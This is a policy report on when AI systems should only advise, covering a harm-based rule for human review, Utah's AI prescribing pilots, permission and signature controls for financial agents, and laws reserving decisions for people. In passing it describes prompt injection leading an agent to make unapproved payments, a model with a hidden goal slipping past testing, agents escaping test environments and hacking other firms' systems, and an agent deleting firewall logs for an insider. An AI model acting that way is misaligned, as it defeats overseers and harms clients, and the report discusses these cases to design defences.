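The cost of the reviewer's time can raise the threshold a lot. Doctronic charged patients $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5, more than the renewal itself. If a needless refusal does $100 of harm, a wrong renewal in the starting example would have to do more than $490 of harm to justify the review, compared with $240 if the doctor's time were free.

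An organisation can use the rule without knowing *e*, *c* and *w* separately, just by counting how often reviewers rightly and wrongly reject recommendations. The Doctronic pilot has produced rough figures of this kind. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommendations to renew. In the remaining cases they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the request. In 97 percent of all cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

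If the second physicians were right, the first ones delayed about nine renewals in every hundred, three with good reason and six without. Review was then worthwhile if a bad renewal does more than twice the harm of a needless request for information, again ignoring the doctor's time. That seems likely, since answering a question is usually a small nuisance. But the sample was small, the physicians reported the data themselves, and a second physician can also be wrong.

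### What the arithmetic leaves out

The rule uses averages, so 40 errors scattered over a year count the same as 40 errors on one morning. A hospital could probably cope with the scattered errors but might not cope with all 40 at once, which could happen if every copy of a model misread the same new drug label.

It also assumes that errors are accidents. If a model had a harmful goal that tests had missed, its measured error rate would be a poor guide to its later behavior. The reviewer's catch rate would also overstate how often she would catch deliberate errors, because it would have been measured on accidental ones that nobody had tried to hide.

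Some decisions belong to particular people even if a machine would be more accurate. A jury, for example, keeps its right to decide even if a program predicts guilt better. Someone could make the rule give this result by setting *H* very high, but that would present a value judgment as a measurement.

The rule can also lead to bad decisions over time. When the reviewer's catch rate falls from 50 to 30 percent, the rule shifts in favour of letting the AI act, even if working with the AI caused the fall. An organisation that applied the rule every year could end up with reviewers who catch almost nothing and conclude that it no longer needs them. The rule leaves out the value of having skilled people later, and spending money on raising *c* might be better than giving up on review.

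Finally, nobody knows *e* exactly. Suppose an AI's error rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent. The average is 4 percent, so for a single batch of cases the threshold is still 2.4. But if doctors review the first few hundred cases, they will probably find out which rate is the true one, and they can stop reviewing if it is the lower one. If the AI acts without review, its owner may never find out. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to begin with review even where the rule slightly favours action, provided that someone uses what the reviewers learn.

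### Four questions about a task

Most organisations have no good estimates of these quantities for a new task, but they can usually tell whether each is likely to be high or low.

**Can anyone undo the action?** If so, *H* is smaller. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish an agent that writes a pending note, which a caseworker can amend, from one that submits a completed filing, which takes a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse. They point out that reversibility depends on the action, not on who approved it. For example, a doctor's approval doesn't make a wrong dose easier to remove from a patient's body. An action is also reversible only if someone notices the mistake in time. A company that keeps backups for 30 days can't restore a deleted file if it notices the loss on day 40.

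**Is there time to review it?** A pilot about to hit the ground has none, while a patient with a week's supply of tablets has plenty. Even when there is time, having too few reviewers makes cases wait in a queue, and *R* rises. Waiting also harms some patients more than others. A three-day delay matters little to someone with acne but may matter a lot to someone who has run out of a heart drug.

**Can the reviewer judge the case independently?** The answer largely determines *c*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person who combined her own information with the AI's perfectly would always add something, so the AI alone would never be the best choice. But people tend to count evidence twice when both they and the AI have used it, as radiologists did in an earlier experiment. When the model includes this mistake, the AI does better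 alone above a certain level of capability.

The level of ability at which an AI should work alone depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. If the overlap is moderate, the AI has to be better than the person by some margin, but if it is severe, being better at all is enough. These results concern idealised decision-makers, but they suggest giving the reviewer information the AI doesn't have. For example, a doctor who phones the patient may learn about a fall last week, whereas rereading the AI's summary can only reveal mistakes in the summary.

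**Does the AI's record come from the same conditions?** An error rate measured on written cases may not hold for patients who forget which drugs they take, and a rate measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. Users may also behave differently once they learn what the system can do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that an outside team found potential vulnerabilities when it tried to trick Doctronic's system, but judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. That judgment doesn't cover people trying to obtain drugs they shouldn't have, and tests with honest patients provide little evidence of how often they would succeed.

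The answers can point in different directions. When an action is permanent and there is no time to review it, the AI needs an excellent record under the same conditions. Without one, it is better not to use the AI for that action. The same is true when mistakes are serious and the reviewer can't judge the cases. If *c* is close to zero, the reviewer adds delay and very little safety, even though people often treat an advisory role as the safe default. The choice then is between improving the review, letting the AI act anyway, and leaving the task to people.

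### Letting the AI pass on some cases

A task can contain both easy and hard cases. Under selective delegation, the AI acts on some of them and passes the rest to a person. The rule then applies to each group separately.

Return to the AI that makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose it is confident about 800 cases and wrong in 1 percent of them, and unsure about the other 200 and wrong in 16 percent. The doctor still catches half of the errors and rejects 5 percent of the correct recommendations in both groups. A wrong action is five times as harmful as a wrongful override, which counts as one unit of harm:

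| Arrangement | Cases reviewed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts on every case | 0 | 200 |
| Doctor reviews every case | 1,000 | 148 |
| Doctor reviews only the 200 unsure cases | 200 | 128 |

Selective delegation does the least harm here, and the doctor reviews only a fifth of the cases. Her wrongful overrides do more harm than her catches prevent when the AI is confident, but not when it is unsure. This result depends on the AI being right more often when it is confident. If it were wrong in 4 percent of cases in both groups, checking only the 200 unsure cases would leave 190 units of harm, much more than checking everything would.

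*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) presents a way to use data to choose which cases an AI should decide and which it should pass to a person, with or without its prediction. The method relies on measurements of how well people decide when they see predictions of varying confidence. These measurements include the effects of laziness, overconfidence and distrust, so the designer doesn't need to separate them or have a theory of how people reason.

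They tested the method in an online experiment in which people checked whether statements were true. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from letting the AI decide, and showing people the prediction added very little. A hospital would need to take its own measurements, because medical staff have years of training and their mistakes can injure someone.

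Someone or something also has to sort the cases. Safin and Balta call it escalation when an agent decides for itself to stop and ask for help, for instance because its confidence is low or the request is ambiguous. This is flexible, but it relies on the AI to recognise its own limits, and the errors that matter most may be those it makes confidently. A designer can instead set rules in advance that the AI can't change. Such rules are cruder and will send some easy cases to a doctor, but anyone can read them and check whether the system follows them.

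### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has used both kinds of sorting in its pilots and has added stages, so that an AI gains authority as its track record grows. Nolla Health's acne pilot is an example.

Nolla's AI evaluates facial images and answers to set questions, then chooses from treatments that doctors have approved. It may prescribe only low-risk drugs that patients put on their skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It may not prescribe anything taken by mouth, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Fixed rules block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale.

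These limits reduce *H* before anyone measures *e*. A patient whose cream irritates her skin can stop using it. The most serious remaining error is probably a missed diagnosis, in which the AI treats another condition as acne. The treatment is not urgent and a doctor can look at the same photographs, so the task itself does not prevent a doctor from reviewing every case. The argument for letting the AI act therefore rests on the shortage of doctors. About one in three Americans lives in an area with poor access to health care, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

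ASCO AI in Oncology describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily after they are issued. In the last stage, physicians review a sample each week. The state's general description of its pilots is stricter at the start, when two physicians independently approve every prescription, and looser at the end, when monthly audits cover at least 10 percent.

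Authority mainly passes to the AI at the end of the first stage. Reviewing a prescription after the patient has it can reveal a pattern of errors and help later patients, but it can't stop that prescription. Utah's AI office has since proposed a law that would make the same distinction. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft would not count checking a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, as "meaningful review". Nolla's second and third stages would therefore lack such review, and the draft would allow the AI to act without it only under a temporary agreement with the state.

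### What 100 clean cases establish

Suppose physicians find no errors in Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. An AI with a true error rate of 3 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of such a run (0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times). A hundred error-free cases therefore establish, at 95 percent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3 percent. A convenient approximation is to divide three by the number of cases:

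| Cases without an error | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An error rate of just under 3 percent might be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be alarming for a blood thinner, where one wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed. The more harm a mistake could do, the more cases a first stage should therefore include.

The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only half, 100 cases with no error found are compatible with a true error rate as high as almost 6 percent. Two physicians who each catch half would together catch three-quarters, as long as they don't tend to miss the same errors, which lowers the upper limit to about 4 percent. This is a good argument for the state's requirement of two independent reviews.

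The cases an AI is judged on must also resemble those it will handle later. Doctronic's pilot was originally due to advance after 250 renewals in total across a list of 192 medicines, or fewer than two per medicine on average. The AI could have gained authority over antidepressants with a clean record made up mostly of renewals for blood-pressure tablets. The state now advances each group of medicines separately, after 250 renewals within that group. This makes the record much more relevant, although it still can't reveal rare errors.

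According to Utah's FAQ, a pilot can apply to move on after hundreds of cases if physicians agreed with at least 95 percent of the AI's decisions and the AI missed none of the cases its fixed rules should have stopped. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations.

Physicians' agreement with an AI is an imperfect measure of its accuracy. A physician who approved everything without looking would produce 100 percent agreement. A careful physician might disagree with a good AI, because doctors often disagree with each other, as the second opinions in the Doctronic pilot showed. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* partly addresses this problem. It calls for companies to report how often physicians disagree with the AI alongside a measured rate of disagreement between physicians. If two doctors differ on 8 percent of cases, an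 AI that differs from them on 6 percent may be doing well. Checking whether the doctors were paying attention would still require planted errors or data on later outcomes.

The pilots have so far measured safety better than benefit. About three months after Doctronic's launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence that patients were better off. It had scheduled most measures of benefit for later phases. Measuring safety first protects early patients, but it means officials could decide to let the AI act before they know how much the extra speed and access help patients, which they need to weigh against the risks.

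### Who should set the terms?

The company knows its system best, but it earns more if the AI acts sooner. In Utah, a company may propose its own benchmarks, but the AI office and the agency that regulates the profession must approve them. The office can't grant an agreement alone. Because its duties include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, it also has some reason to want the pilots to succeed.

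Doctors know what can go wrong, but they felt left out. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned late of the Doctronic agreement and strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Doctors also have a professional interest in who may prescribe, so their objections should be weighed carefully, but they should not have a veto. The board now has a working group that comments on proposals, and the state says outside evaluators will examine new ones.

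The rule suggests assigning the factual questions and the value judgment to different people. People with no stake in the answer should measure *e*, *c* and *w*. Deciding how many delayed prescriptions are as bad as one dangerous one is a value judgment. Patients bear both harms, so officials who answer to the public should make that judgment openly, after hearing from patients as well as doctors. An individual patient can still refuse to use the AI, but she can't judge its error rate from her own experience, so someone else should check it even if she consents.

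Whoever authorizes an AI to act should be answerable for the result. In Utah's pilots, every prescription goes out under a physician's name and licence, even in the later stages, when she may not have seen it. It is fair to hold her responsible for the protocol and the audits, but only if she had the power to change them.

### When should an AI go back to advising?

Authority is safer to grant if someone can take it back. Utah requires companies to report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report immediately pauses the AI's power to act, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The first period of an agreement can also last no more than 12 months, after which the AI loses its authority unless officials extend the agreement.

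Waiting for a severe event means waiting until at least one patient has been harmed. The rule can provide an earlier trigger. Suppose a wrong action is five times as harmful as a wrongful override, and the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors but rejects 5 percent of its correct recommendations. Review then becomes worthwhile once the AI's error rate rises above about 2 percent, and an auditor could watch for signs that the rate has passed that level.

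Small audits can be slow to reveal a rise in an AI's error rate. Suppose an AI issues 800 prescriptions a month, physicians audit 10 percent of them, and a software update raises the error rate from 1 percent to 5 percent. If the policy is to restore full review whenever an audit of 80 prescriptions finds three or more errors, the first monthly audit has about a 77 percent chance of catching the change. The same rule would cause a false alarm in about 5 percent of months when the error rate is still 1 percent. By the time the first audit after the update is complete, about 40 patients will have received a wrong prescription, even if the auditors miss nothing.

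Some changes make the old record less relevant and so justify a return to review before any errors appear. Examples are a new version of the model, a new group of patients and an addition to the drug list. The return could be brief. Physicians might review the first few hundred prescriptions from a new version, then restore its authority if the results held up. Since the main drawback of a temporary return is the time it takes, restoring review should require less evidence than removing it.

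All of this requires people who can take the work back. If full review resumes, a company issuing 800 prescriptions a month needs physicians to check all 800, and it may no longer employ enough of them. Those who remain may be out of practice. A regulator could ask for proof that the company can return to full review before letting an AI act, for example by having the company run one unannounced week of full review each year and report how long patients waited.

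## How can an advisory limit be built into an AI agent?

An organisation that wants an AI agent only to advise can tell the agent not to act, or give it no means of acting. Suppose a client of a wealth management firm owes $40,000 in tax, due in ten days. The firm's AI agent reads her accounts, finds $15,000 in cash, proposes selling $25,000 of a bond fund to cover the rest, and fills in the payment details. The firm wants a human adviser to decide whether the sale and payment go ahead.

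The firm could give the agent full access to the accounts and instruct it never to pay anyone without approval. The agent would probably obey almost every time. But a language model can misread an instruction or lose track of it during a long task. It can also follow a conflicting instruction hidden in an email, an attack called prompt injection. If the firm needed 50,000 plans a year and the agent disobeyed once in every 10,000, it would make about five unapproved payments a year.

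In the other design, the agent has no password, key or tool that can move money. It might still try to pay the tax bill, but the bank's computer would reject the request, whatever prompted it. According to Desai and Riedl (2026), separating the program that makes requests from the server that decides whether to carry them out is arguably a stronger constraint than the law places on human agents. The law mostly punishes a dishonest adviser after she has taken the money, while a server can stop the transfer.

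### Building the payment planner

The agent needs to see balances, bills and the tax due on each possible sale, so the firm gives it tools that can read these records but not change them. Safin and Balta rank agents by what they can access. Agents at the first level work only with the text they receive, and those at the second also use safe local tools. Agents at the third level read outside sources, those at the fourth write drafts or make other changes that are easy to undo, and those at the fifth make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. The payment planner is at the third level when it reads records and the fourth when it saves a draft.

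Read-only access can still distort an agent's advice. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) tested 13 agents in 325,000 experiments on choosing flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Given identical requests, eight agents systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users. Some did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which can't be explained by wealthier people wanting better flights. Hiding financial details largely removed the difference. A payment planner needs those details, so its firm would have to check the advice for this bias instead.

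The agent also needs credentials, the digital keys that identify it to the bank, and these should be read-only. If the client gave the agent her password, the bank might not be able to tell them apart, and the agent would have all her authority. The brokerage Charles Schwab is blocking agents that try to log in this way, according to Cohen's *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest American banks also turn away agents using a customer's login. Outside agents can see accounts at these banks but can't move money on their own. A limit enforced by the bank holds even if the firm that built the agent has made a mistake.

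Someone still has to pay the tax bill. The adviser could enter the payment herself, which is the purest form of advisory limit. Or the firm could build a separate payment service that holds the key to the account and pays only with the adviser's signed approval. This second option is close to an approval role, except that the agent never makes the payment.

A digital signature is a number computed from a secret key and the exact contents of a message. If the adviser signs a payment of $40,000 to the tax authority and a software fault changes it to $400,000, the signature no longer matches and the payment service rejects the payment. Each approval also needs its own reference number, so that the service can't pay the same bill twice. The adviser should see the payee and amount held by the payment service rather than the agent's summary, which could be wrong.

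*Agentic Asset Execution Layer for PRECOP* (2026), a developer's design for Bitcoin payments, works much like this. The agent can look up balances without asking anyone, but a person must sign each batch of payments with her own digital wallet. The payment keys never leave a protected component, which checks her signature before using them. *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), a proposal submitted to the body that develops internet standards, also places the control at the point where a recommendation would take effect.

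The payment service should have its own limits, because advisers make mistakes too. It could reject any payment above $50,000 or to a payee the client hasn't approved, even with a valid signature. Limits on totals matter as much as limits on single payments. If payments were capped at $500 each with no daily limit, a fault that repeated a $500 payment 1,000 times would cost $500,000. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop it after four payments.

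A speaker at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, recommended replacing yes-or-no permissions with budgets for how much an agent can do and how quickly. A person has to press Enter on the agent's behalf if a permission is too narrow, and a small bug can do a lot of damage if it is too broad. A budget above zero would let the payment planner pay small bills by itself, so it would no longer be purely advisory.

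The firm also needs a log of what the agent read, which version of the plan the adviser saw, what she signed and what the service paid. The agent must not be able to edit this log. Even then, a tool may do things that the firm's monitoring doesn't record, and a log of every step in a ten-day task can be too long for anyone to read.

Finally, the firm must be able to revoke the agent's access. It helps if credentials expire after each job and the system checks permissions at every request. If the system checks only when the agent starts each morning, revoking access at noon may have no effect until the next day. Revoking access also doesn't cancel a payment the adviser has already signed, so the payment service needs its own way to cancel approvals. Once the agent is cut off, someone must take over the tax bill before it is due.

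Payment networks could also restrict agents from outside. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that withdrawing access to networks such as Visa and SWIFT could serve as a "kill switch". This would work only for agents that depend on those networks.

### Arca's account of its own design

Arca, a wealth management company, says it runs agents under this kind of limit. Its lead AI engineer, Aman Singh, described the system in an October 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People*. The agents analyse a client's finances and propose what to do, in tasks that can take up to ten days and pass between several people. Human advisers make all trades and move all money. Singh said the safety restrictions are "fully deterministic", meaning that fixed rules, rather than the model, determine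 when they apply.

This is the company's description of its own product, and Neely (2026) points out in *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)* that its performance has not been verified. Neely, a consultant on AI governance, still admires the design because a boundary in software doesn't depend on anyone staying alert for days.

The boundary also doesn't cover everything the agents do. According to *Our Investment in Arca*, a post by General Catalyst, one of the company's investors, the agents update records and open accounts after an adviser meets a client. If they do this without a person's approval, they are advisory for payments and trades but autonomous for some paperwork.

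### Where the design can leak

An agent without a payment tool can still cause a payment. Suppose the agent saves a tax payment as a draft, and the bank's software sends all saved payments at 5 p.m. The agent's developers thought it could only write drafts, and the payment system's developers thought only staff could save payments. Requiring a signature for every payment, whether a person or software created it, would fix this.

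Broad tools can also let an agent act in ways that aren't obvious. A tool called "account lookup" might let the agent change the client's address as well as read it, and a tool that controls a web browser can usually do anything the logged-in user can. The firm should therefore list the operations the agent may perform with each tool and block the rest. Arca's agents write code to work with client data, and Singh said another system translates the code into a strict format, discards the original and checks the result. This allows far fewer unexpected commands than running the code directly.

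People can pass on advice without checking it. An adviser might forward the plan to the payments team without reading it, and the team might make the payments because they assume she checked it. Her signature proves that she approved the plan, but not that she read it. Neely adds that even a careful adviser decides "inside a frame the agent built".

Another agent may also read the plan. If the planner marks its plan "ready" and a second agent pays everything with that label, the two together can move money without a person's consent, even though the planner can't do so alone. The second agent should also need the adviser's signature before it pays.

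Boundaries around agents can also fail outright. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that agents left test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Stanciuc also reports that the European Commission is assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations as early as December 2026.

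### The allied cyber agencies' guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance recommends most of the controls described above, including minimal permissions, short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, signed commands and logs that agents can't write to. It also proposes separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that one agent gathers information and another acts on it.

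The agencies want system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. For payments, that means the agent pauses at a fixed step, however confident it is. Safin and Balta call this pause a checkpoint.

One of the agencies' invented scenarios shows why they emphasize permissions so heavily. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider isn't authorized to delete them.

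In the other, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. A read-only payment planner would limit the damage, since an attacker who took it over could see the client's accounts and corrupt the plan but couldn't send the money.

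The agencies' overall advice is stricter than these controls suggest. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, start small and expand gradually. Where possible, organisations should consider simpler solutions, such as dropping a pointless process instead of automating it. Taken literally, the advice would rule out the payment planner even though it can't pay anyone, because a client's finances are sensitive. But the agencies also describe how to approve high-stakes actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks. The guidance draws on security practice and doesn't measure how much each control reduces harm.

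### Autonomy certificates

A client or another company can't easily tell what limits an agent has. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy an agent is allowed. The levels are the five user roles described earlier, from operator to observer. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment, and other developers and agents could read it.

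An outside body would issue the certificates. Feng and colleagues suggest a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would supply a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for changes.

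Feng and colleagues propose a test to determine an agent's level of autonomy, because its code doesn't fully show how it and its user interact. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person or another AI begins by approving or rejecting its actions, then gives more help in each round until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level.

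This test fits advisory limits poorly. If the task is to write a plan for the tax bill, the payment planner may succeed alone and receive the highest autonomy rating, although it can't make payments. If the task is to pay the bill, it can't succeed without a person and receives a lower rating. A certificate for an advisory agent would need to name the actions the agent can't take. It would also need to say who counts as a user, because Feng and colleagues' definition includes other AI agents, so an agent certified to seek its user's approval might get it from another AI agent.

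Changing the agent's specifications or environment could void the certificate. Feng and colleagues give two examples, adding a tool that can alter a database and moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. The developer would then have to apply again, though minor updates could go through faster. Reapplying could become a burden if changes are frequent. Arca's software chooses among several models for each task, so a certificate would have to cover every model it might choose, and adding a new one could mean another application.

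### What an outsider can check

An outside auditor can test many of these limits. She could use the payment planner's credentials to attempt a transfer from a test account, alter one digit of a signed approval, submit the same approval twice, and time how long revocation takes. A fixed rule produces the same result every time, so one rejected transfer is stronger evidence that the limit works than one case of a model following an instruction. But that test covers only one route to the account, and she would have to test every tool that might reach it.

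She could also compare the bank's statements with the signed approvals. If the bank records 12,000 payments and the firm can produce only 11,990 valid signatures, ten payments need explaining. The bank keeps its own records, so the firm can't hide a payment by leaving it out of its log.

Outsiders can learn other facts only if the operator shares them. The auditor may have tested a copy of the agent, while the live version has a new tool or a temporary permission that someone forgot to remove. The allied agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. This would help an auditor check that the live version matches the tested copy, but it wouldn't show whether the permissions were right. Outsiders also can't easily see whether advisers share their signing keys or how long they spend reading each plan.

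Failures that never reach a person are the hardest to find. If the agent overlooks a client's tax bill, it writes no plan, so the adviser has nothing to sign and no payment looks wrong. To find such cases, the operator would have to let the auditor choose some clients at random and review their accounts without starting from the agent's work.

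## Which laws reserve decisions for people?

A company can drop its own advisory limit at any time, while a legal limit lasts until officials change or waive it, as Utah did for its prescribing pilots. But lawmakers have to define the difference between advising and deciding, and a company can sometimes comply with the wording without giving a person any real say.

Suppose a patient recovering from a broken hip asks her health insurer to pay for two more weeks in a rehabilitation clinic. The insurer's AI reads the request and recommends refusal. A licensed doctor employed by the insurer signs the refusal six seconds later, without opening the patient's record. Doctors at Cigna reportedly signed refusals even faster. Whether the refusal is lawful depends on where the patient lives, because governments have used different methods to keep people in charge of decisions.

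### Barring AI from the decision

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025, applies when a health insurer uses AI or other software to help judge whether care is medically necessary. *California SB 1120* (2024) provides that the software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

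An analysis of SB 1120 by the California Assembly shows that earlier law already gave these decisions to licensed clinicians. The bill added rules about the software, which must use the patient's own clinical information and can't rely solely on group data. Insurers must also let regulators inspect the software.

The ban covers refusals, delays and changes, but not approvals. The sentence that reserves medical necessity for clinicians refers to an older rule about denials and modifications, so an insurer can probably let AI approve requests by itself. This is sensible if a wrongful refusal harms a patient while a wrongful approval mostly costs money. The ban on delay is harder to apply. If AI immediately approves 700 of 1,000 requests and sends the rest to doctors, those 300 patients wait longer than the others, but perhaps no longer than they would have without AI. The law sets deadlines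 of five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, but doesn't settle whether sorting requests counts as delaying them.

In the hip patient's case, the insurer has formally complied with the ban on refusals by AI, because a doctor signed the refusal. But it has probably broken the requirement to review the patient's history, because the doctor never opened the record. The insurer could reply that the AI's summary on the doctor's screen contained everything the doctor needed. The law sets no minimum review time and doesn't expressly require the doctor to read the original documents, so a regulator would need to know what the screen showed and how long the doctor looked at it.

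Another provision, which might be easier to use, requires the insurer to ensure that its software does not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee". Read literally, this would cover a patient who went home too early and fell, no matter how long the doctor had spent on her case. A court might read it more narrowly, since even a careful insurer sometimes refuses care that a patient turns out to need.

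Illinois takes a similar approach to mental health. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 1 August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan if a professional reviews and approves it. It may also handle appointments, bills and notes, but clients must agree in writing before it works on a recorded or transcribed session.

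The rule on treatment plans is an ordinary advisory limit, because the AI may propose a plan but a person must adopt it. The ban on detecting emotions applies much earlier in the task. If an AI detected signs of despair in a transcript and alerted the therapist, its use might break the law even though she would make every decision.

The Act doesn't apply to the refusal of rehabilitation, since the insurer isn't offering therapy. But a therapist could behave much like the insurer's doctor and approve an AI's treatment plan in six seconds, barely reviewing it. The Act doesn't define "review". It also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, which gives chatbot makers a reason to avoid the word "therapy". Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it is unclear how the rules apply to psychiatrists.

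### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

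*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, made it harder for companies to get around the word "solely" by adding a person at the end of the process. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. The agency disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the details as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

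The court held that calculating a score can be a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the applicant's score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the bank hadn't calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if no applicant complains.

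A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was far from obvious that a score is a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The legal line between advice and decision therefore depends partly on how the recipient uses the score. The same SCHUFA score could be a decision if the bank receiving it nearly always follows it, but only advice if the bank studies the whole application.

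If the hip patient's insurer were German and its doctors accepted nearly all of the AI's recommendations, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, despite the doctor's signature. The argument would be stronger if another company supplied the AI, as SCHUFA supplied the scores. An insurer that runs its own AI can explain both the recommendation and the refusal, so the gap that worried the court in the SCHUFA case wouldn't arise.

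The patient could still argue that the doctor's part was a sham. In 2018, European data protection authorities adopted joint guidelines that require human oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had taken part in the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

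The insurer's contract with the patient also wouldn't be enough to justify an automated refusal. Article 22 bars automated decisions based on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in both cases. If the six-second signature doesn't count as human involvement, the refusal is probably unlawful without such consent or such a law.

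However, a high acceptance rate does not by itself show that doctors are approving the AI's recommendations without review. Suppose 98 percent of the AI's recommended refusals are correct. Doctors who read every record carefully would accept about 98 percent of them, and doctors who read nothing would accept 100 percent. A court that looked only at the rate could hardly tell the two groups apart, and it would be more likely to classify the AI's advice as a decision when the advice was good. The test described earlier, in which doctors decide some cases without seeing the recommendation, would give the court better evidence.

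The judgment may apply well beyond credit. On the day the court issued it, Hamburg's data protection commissioner discussed what it meant for AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the contract exception, so that companies could use it even where a person could have made the decision.

### Requiring oversight without banning action

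The EU's AI Act leaves most AI systems free to act. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially if the system makes recommendations. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an AI could act alone while a person monitors it.

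Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But police, border and asylum authorities are exempt if EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate, and a false match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

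These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A developer that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This rewards developers for launching early and then leaving the design alone, even if they learn how to improve oversight.

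The Act might not cover the refusal of rehabilitation even after 2027. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but doesn't mention a private insurer's decisions on claims. The list also covers AI that helps public authorities decide who receives benefits and healthcare, so a public health fund using the same software would probably have to comply.

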